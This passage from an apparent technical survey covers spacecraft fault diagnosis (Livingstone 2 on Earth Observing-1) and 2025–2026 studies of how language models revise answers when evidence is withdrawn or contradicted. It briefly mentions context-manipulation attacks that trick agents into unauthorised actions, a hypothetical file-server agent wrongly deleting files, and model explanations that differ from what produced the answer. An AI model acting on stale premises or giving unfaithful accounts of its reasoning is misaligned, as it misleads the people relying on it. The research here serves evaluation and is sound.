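The version of Livingstone on Deep Space 1 kept only one hypothesis about the spacecraft, according to NASA Tech Briefs (2007). It worked out each new state from the previous one and the latest readings. If it had picked the wrong explanation, it had to fit all later readings to that mistake.

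Its successor, Livingstone 2, keeps several hypotheses and can revise past diagnoses. Kurien and Nayak's *Back to the Future for Consistency-Based Trajectory Tracking* describes a way to do this without storing every possible history. The program keeps a small set of likely histories and a summary of older events. If new readings rule out the whole set, it revises its assumptions about the past.

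In September 2004, NASA uploaded the diagnostic program Livingstone 2 to Earth Observing-1, a satellite that photographs the Earth. The program diagnosed faults in two cameras and a data recorder but did not repair them. In *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, Hayden, Sweet and colleagues defined 17 test scenarios, two without faults and 15 with one simulated fault each. They had run eight in orbit when they wrote the paper, and all eight succeeded.

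One test shows the benefit of keeping a second hypothesis. A camera cover had two position sensors, one for "fully open" and one for "fully closed". The team made the "fully open" sensor fail, and the satellite then commanded the cover to open. The sensor still showed "not fully open", so Livingstone 2 listed two explanations, either that the sensor had failed or that the cover had stuck partway. Later the satellite commanded the cover to close, and the "fully closed" sensor showed that it had. Because a stuck cover could not have closed, the failed sensor was the only explanation left.

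A program that had committed to the stuck-cover diagnosis would have needed to assume another fault to explain the second reading. On a spacecraft that repaired itself, it might also have stopped using a working camera before that reading arrived. However, nobody ran the two versions on the same faults. The command that settled the question was part of the normal photographing routine. Livingstone 2 did not choose it to test the diagnoses, whereas the General Diagnostic Engine chooses measurements for that purpose.

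Livingstone 2 could still miss a fault. In a ground test, the team simulated a fault in which a camera's data gate did not open on command. The satellite commanded the gate to open and then to close again before any reading of the open state had arrived. The readings showed a closed gate, as expected, so Livingstone 2 reported no fault. It assumes there are no faults until a reading contradicts this, so it misses any fault that doesn't affect the readings. Hayden and colleagues expected it to miss the same fault in orbit.

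Delayed readings can also cause false alarms. If Livingstone 2 compares a new command with an old reading, it may find a contradiction where there is no fault. The team therefore added temporary modes such as "opening", which are consistent with any reading, and a timer that ends them. The program makes no prediction about a component until its timer runs out, which reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults in that component.

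The satellite's processor was also too slow for a full search. In one scenario, two pairs of faults explained the readings equally well. Livingstone 2 reported one pair in orbit and the other on the ground, because it stopped before it had found both. The missing explanation followed from the model and the readings, so this was logical uncertainty on a working satellite. An agent could choose an action that was safe under every listed hypothesis but unsafe under one that the program had not had time to list.

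Hayden and colleagues suggest that a similar model might have saved Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators believe that a sensor in the landing gear falsely signalled touchdown during the descent, and that the software shut off the engine too early. A model that included altitude would have exposed the contradiction between being high above the ground and having landed. But engineers had written a requirement to ignore the sensor above 40 metres that never reached the software's specification, and whoever built the model could have left out the same fact.

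*Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, by people who had worked on both flight experiments, reports that no spacecraft project later adopted the technology in its operations.

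## Language models whose supporting evidence is withdrawn

Engineers wrote Livingstone's model of Deep Space 1 by hand, so they knew which assumptions it could withdraw. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained to predict text, usually has no list of the assumptions it can withdraw. They are scattered through a conversation, among instructions, guesses and outdated facts. If somebody withdraws a statement, the original stays in the conversation, above the message that cancels it.

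### Keeping an answer after losing a reason for it

Suppose a rule says to choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5. B has priority, so B is the right choice. If somebody then withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice, because B has the highest score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, withdrawing B's priority would have changed the right choice from B to A.

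*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether language models can tell these cases apart. The model answers a question, reads a message that withdraws some of the evidence, and answers the same question again. It can still see the earlier conversation, including its first answer. Withdrawing a statement does not assert its opposite, just as "out" in Doyle's truth maintenance system does not mean false.

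They used four sets of material:

- **SimplePriority**, which they wrote for the study, uses the rule about candidates, with scores from 1 to 999.
- **bAbI** contains reports of people's movements. If Mary went to the kitchen and then the garden, withdrawing the second report puts her back in the kitchen.
- **FOLIO** asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises, one of which the message withdraws.
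- **ProofWriter** has facts and rules that can support a statement in more than one way. Anne might be quiet because blue people are quiet and she is blue, and also because kind people are quiet and she is kind. The message withdraws three items at once.

Each set has at least 1,000 test questions, and the original answer remains correct in half of them. The FOLIO questions come from only 24 problems, which the researchers expanded by renaming people, reordering premises and negating conclusions, so they vary less than separately written questions would.

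The study tested ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model gave its second answer in two ways, directly and after writing a short reason. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Material | First answer | Original answer still right: direct | Original answer still right: with reason | New answer needed: direct | New answer needed: with reason |
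|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On SimplePriority, the models almost always chose the right candidate at first. After the withdrawal, they dropped that candidate in more than half of the cases where they should have kept it.

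The 93.1% score on cases that need a new answer is weak evidence of good reasoning. OLMo-3-7B scored 98.9% on those cases and 0.2% on the others, roughly what a program would score by always switching away from the candidate who had lost priority. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the new answer is always "unknown", so a model could get all of these cases right by answering "unknown" after every withdrawal.

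Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When answering directly, Qwen3-14B kept the right candidate 17.1% of the time and Qwen3-32B 97.8%. But Qwen3-32B kept a correct answer in only 40.8% of the FOLIO cases and 28.2% of the ProofWriter cases. All ten models are far smaller than the strongest models of 2026, so these figures do not show how well the strongest models would do.

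Several earlier tests could not have exposed this fault. Belief-R (2024) tests whether a conclusion still stands after premises are added, but does not withdraw premises. DEFREASING, a 2025 dataset by Allaway and McKeown, covers generalisations such as "birds fly" and the properties that particular kinds inherit. ReviseQA (2025) removes premises only when the answer should change, and in DeltaLogic (2026) the answer becomes "unknown" whenever support is removed. A model that gave up every conclusion after a withdrawal would therefore do well on the removals in ReviseQA and DeltaLogic.

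### Errors in the models' reasoning

The models' written reasons show some of the errors they make. In one example, candidate S had priority and also the highest score, 837. After S lost priority, two of the Gemma models chose X, writing that X had the highest score at 774. They had treated S's loss of priority as disqualifying it. In a ProofWriter example, Qwen3-14B wrote that no remaining fact or rule asserted the statement, and then answered "false" instead of "unknown". Llama-3.1-8B found the rule that still supported a conclusion but missed that the fact the rule needed still held. The researchers picked examples that many models got wrong, so the examples don't show how common each kind of error is.

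The conversation already contained everything the models needed, so these errors came from failing to work out what followed from it. Telling the models to recheck helped little. Instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy in five models from 41.9% to 45.2% when the original answer was still right and the model answered directly. General advice to be careful raised it by 1.4 points.

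Park and colleagues also tested the effect of blocking attention, the mechanism that lets a language model's calculation at one word draw on stored results from earlier words. They blocked it from the last position of the prompt to the original evidence, to the model's first answer, or to both. In the SimplePriority cases where the answer should stay the same, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9 points. Blocking both lowered accuracy by 39.3 points on bAbI but made almost no difference on FOLIO.

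These results do not show where in the model the reassessment happens or fails. Other words in the prompt may already carry information from the blocked text, and the comparison runs had their own first answers.

In another experiment, the researchers derived a pattern of internal activity from the instructions to reassess and injected it into one layer of the model at a time. Injecting it into some layers improved results on both kinds of case, while injecting it into others improved results on one kind and worsened them on the other. They tested this only on the training examples.

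The models were also asked whether they needed to look at the evidence again. When no evidence had been withdrawn, they said yes at most 4% of the time on average. Withdrawing evidence raised that figure, but on three of the four sets it was lower when the original answer was still right. These answers are the models' own reports and don't show which evidence they used.

Training worked much better than instructions. The researchers trained five models on correct second answers, separately for each dataset. Average accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points, and Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on SimplePriority. But models trained on SimplePriority gained only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.8 on FOLIO. The models seem to have learned mostly the particular task. A company could train its file-server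 agent on the kinds of withdrawal it expects, but could not rely on that training for new kinds.

### Conflicts that nobody announces

In those tests, a message specifies which statement to withdraw. People rarely do this in ordinary conversation. A user might say they cycle to work every day and, months later, mention a broken leg without saying that they have stopped cycling.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios like this and placed them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments). They asked three questions about each. For the cyclist, they asked whether the user still cycles to work. They also asked for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", a premise that a good reply has to reject. Finally, they asked for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning the bicycle or the leg.

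The best model Chao and colleagues evaluated answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer ones may do better. They found that systems often retrieved the up-to-date information but did not act on it in their replies. The models also tended to accept an outdated premise in a question.

The broken leg is new information, like the extra flight the traveller heard about, but the model has to work out its effect on the commute for itself. This is harder when a change in one part of the user's life affects another. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, where it has come to escape relentless dry heat. The model is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. However, the user might be on holiday, so the "correct" answer is itself a default assumption.

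The models in *STALE* often kept a belief they should have dropped, while those in the retraction study often dropped one they should have kept. Perhaps an explicit withdrawal prompts a model to change its answer whether or not it should, and without one the model tends to carry on as before. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and materials. *DERELAB* (2026), which generates conversations with a formally checked answer at every turn, reports that nearly all the models it tested showed confirmation bias, a tendency to favour what one already believes. It also found cases in which a model had the right answer available but did not output it.

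### Turning a conversation into a dependency map

Since language models are unreliable at this bookkeeping, a separate program could do it. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, built a verifier that checks whether a model's next reply depends on anything the conversation has abandoned. It works as follows:

1. A language model called the Interpreter reads each new utterance and translates it into one or more of eight operations: observe, hypothesise, support, undermine, revise, expand awareness, resolve and question. "Expand awareness" covers possibilities that nobody had considered before. The Interpreter also identifies the claims involved.
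2. An ordinary program applies the operations to a dependency map. Each claim has a record that lists the other records it depends on and gives its standing, which is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.
3. To check a proposed reply, the program starts from the record of the claim it makes and follows the dependencies. The reply is "grounded" if every record it reaches is active or resolved.
4. If somebody withdraws a premise, the program follows the links in the opposite direction. It finds the records that depend on the premise directly, then the records that depend on those, until it finds no more.

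Their main example is a conversation between three engineers about a failure that has spread through several services. The login and payment services share a data store, which is refusing connections. In simplified form, the conversation produces these records:

| What an engineer says | Operation | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| The login service is rejecting tokens as expired | Observe | Adds an active record |
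| The failing store may be causing the payment errors | Hypothesise | Adds "Payment" |
| It may be causing the login errors too | Hypothesise | Adds "Login" |
| But a failing store would give a different error code | Undermine | Marks "Login" as weakened |
| So the login errors have another cause | Revise | Marks "Login" as abandoned |
| Expired tokens make the website retry again and again | Hypothesise | Adds "Retries", which depends on the expired tokens |
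| The retries may be overloading the store | Hypothesise | Adds "Overload", which depends on "Retries" |
| That explains the whole failure | Resolve | Marks "Overload" as resolved and makes "Payment" depend on it |

If the report of expired tokens turns out to be wrong, the search finds "Retries", then "Overload", then "Payment". A search that stopped after one step would find only "Retries".

Each search visits every record and link at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the map. It needs no further language model calls.

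Updating the map can take longer, because the program also keeps a list of every situation that the conversation has not ruled out. To keep updates manageable, He and colleagues assume at most 12 participants, a finite list of situations, and no cycles among the claims that count against one another. They show that an update then takes time polynomial in the number of situations and records. But the number of situations can grow exponentially, because each new proposition can double it. The 15 propositions in the debugging conversation allow up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 situations.

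#### Two gaps in the records

He et al. say that their retraction search flags exactly the conclusions that lose support, but this is true only if a conclusion needs all of its recorded supporters. The verifier treats a claim as grounded only if every supporter on its list still stands, and the "support" operation adds new evidence to that same list. A claim with two independent pieces of evidence fails the check if either one is abandoned, so extra evidence makes it more likely to fail. In the example with the candidates, a record that listed both B's priority and B's score would fail as soon as B lost priority. The language models made the same mistake.

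An ATMS avoids this because a label can list several environments, any one of which is enough to support the conclusion. The verifier could do the same by keeping a separate record for each argument, but somebody would have to tell the Interpreter to do so. Even when each conclusion has several justifications, a program can recompute which conclusions still have support in time proportional to the size of the map, so speed is not a reason to leave out alternatives.

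The verifier also accepts circular support. If two active records depend only on each other, both pass the check. Doyle's system would reject them because it requires well-founded support. The debugging example contains a circle, because the final step also makes "Retries" depend on "Overload". This circle is harmless, since "Retries" also depends on the observation about expired tokens.

#### Measured results

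The clearest results come from a benchmark that feeds the system up to 18,332 numbered facts and later replaces 35–40% of them. Some questions need one fact and others need several linked facts. He and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which facts to show a model. For GPT-4o mini, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Facts shown to the model | One fact needed | Several facts needed |
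|---|---|---|
| Those most similar to the question, current or outdated | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Those most similar to the question, current only | 98.0 | 22.8 |
| Current facts found by following links from the question | 97.0 | 71.5 |

Removing outdated facts accounts for all of the gain on the simple questions. On the harder ones, most of it comes from following links, which is a better way of finding facts and has little to do with retraction.

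In ReviseQA, the model has to reconsider a conclusion after each of seven changes to the premises. GPT-4o got all seven conclusions right in 16.1% of scenarios on its own, 24.2% with ordinary retrieval and 34.8% with the verifier. In a set of long everyday conversations, the verifier raised the average score from 0.202 to 0.249 out of 1 when the relevant evidence had changed, and made no significant difference when it had not.

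The retraction search was exact on all 64 scenarios from a set of medical and financial case files, while a one-step search was exact on 13. GPT-4o was exact on 61 when it read a whole file's record of dependencies and on all 64 when it read only the relevant part. The retraction search's main advantage over GPT-4o is therefore cost, since a search took less than a millionth of a second and each GPT-4o call with the whole record cost about 13 cents. All these comparisons supplied the correct dependencies in advance.

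### Translating text into assumptions

The accuracy of a dependency map depends on the translation that produced it. On ReviseQA, the Interpreter recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 cases where a premise relevant to the conclusion was withdrawn. But every change in the benchmark is explicit, which makes the translation easy.

The debugging conversation is more natural, and the Interpreter did much worse on it. Even with full definitions of the operations and a summary of the current map, Claude Sonnet 4 chose exactly the right operations for 63% of the 13 turns and GPT-4o for 52%. Two smaller models did so for about 30%. At the four turning points, such as when the engineers abandon a hypothesis, Claude Sonnet 4 was exactly right 30% of the time, GPT-4o 50%, and one of the smaller models never. These results come from a single conversation, which the researchers wrote themselves and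 ran five times for each model. The test scored only the choice of operation, not whether the Interpreter recorded the right dependencies.

The risk of missing a dependency adds up along a chain of reasoning, as the small risks in the 200 subroutines did. If the Interpreter has a 95% chance of recording each link, independently of the others, it will record all the links in a ten-link chain only about 60% of the time. When a link is missing, a retraction search stops there and doesn't reach the conclusions beyond it.

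The operation definitions don't cover the conflicts that *STALE* tests. "Revise" applies when a speaker explicitly retracts or contradicts a claim, so the broken leg would enter the map as a new observation and "the user cycles to work" would remain active.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, address those conflicts with what they describe as a truth maintenance system for an agent's memories. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the old address as superseded and follows links to the memories that depended on it, such as restaurant suggestions. It keeps the old records to answer questions about the past. The system made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 11 when it did not follow links, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benchmark supplied the links between memories, and Wang and colleagues leave extracting them from text to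 later work.

Even an Interpreter that translated every sentence perfectly would miss unstated assumptions. Suppose the file-server agent writes, "The clean-up program deletes only temporary files, so I will run it." The map would show that the decision depends on the program deleting only temporary files, but not that it also depends on the folder-name subroutine never returning a blank name and on the program not following links. If the agent later found an input that produced a blank name, a search from that discovery would not reach the decision, and the plan would still appear grounded. Livingstone's model omitted the executive's threads in the same way.

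A model's written reasons may also differ from whatever produced its answer. In the retraction study, some models stated the rule about scores correctly and then chose a candidate without comparing the scores. An Interpreter reading such an explanation would record that the choice depended on the scores, giving the agent a justification that played no part in the choice.

### From better records to safer actions

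In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) proposes connecting such records directly to decisions. A person and an AI assistant keep a shared list of premises, each marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The assistant may take an important action only if every premise the action depends on is committed, or if the person overrides the rule and the system logs the risk.

Jain's example is a physics student who scores 85% on practice drills. The teacher is about to move on to harder material, on the assumption that a good drill score means the student understands. The system would mark this assumption as contested because the student cannot explain the idea in class, and would suggest a short test of understanding before the teacher moves on. It would prioritize checks that could change the decision and were worth the time they took.

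This is closer to what the file-server agent needs than a check on its replies, because it applies before the agent acts. With ten minutes left, the agent would have to trace the subroutine, wait, or ask a person to accept the risk. But an assumption can block an action only if someone has listed it. Jain predicts faster decisions of the same quality and more appropriate trust in the assistant, but reports no experiment.

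*Reasoning Alignment for Agentic AI* (Rienstra, van der Torre and Yu, 2025) studies a cautious method that such a system might use, called full-meet revision. When new information conflicts with an agent's beliefs, the method finds every set of old beliefs that is consistent with the new information and to which no other old belief can be added without contradiction. It keeps only the beliefs that appear in all of these sets. In the example about John and Pedro, any one of the three original beliefs could be false, so the method gives up all three.

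Rienstra and colleagues prove that a system of arguments and counterarguments can produce exactly the same result. The system builds arguments from consistent sets of statements, lets an argument attack any other whose premises it contradicts, and disables attacks that rest on old beliefs alone. A user could see from the arguments why the agent dropped a belief. Rienstra and colleagues suggest using the system as a specification for agents that include neural networks, but their results are purely symbolic and do not address how to obtain the beliefs from a network.

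Almeida and Casals argue that belief revision is now mature enough to build into real agents, partly because small devices have become much more powerful. They note that the theory needs a ranking of which beliefs to give up first, but offers little guidance on algorithms or on how to obtain the ranking from users or data. Their survey is meant to prepare for a practical design, which they leave to later work.

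None of these studies measures whether dependency records lead an agent to take better or safer actions. *STALE* comes closest, with a request for a commuting plan, but it scores only the written reply. He and colleagues cite attacks that trick agents into unauthorised actions by manipulating their context, but their experiments score only answers to questions. More consistent answers might lead to safer actions, but an agent can also act on a withdrawn premise and later answer a question about that premise correctly.

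In a direct test, researchers would give the same agents the same jobs on a copy of a server, with and without dependency records, under the same time limit. The instructions would state some of the false assumptions, and the agents could discover the others only by tracing code. The researchers would count the files each agent wrongly deleted. They would also count the safe jobs it refused, since an agent that never ran the clean-up program would delete nothing.
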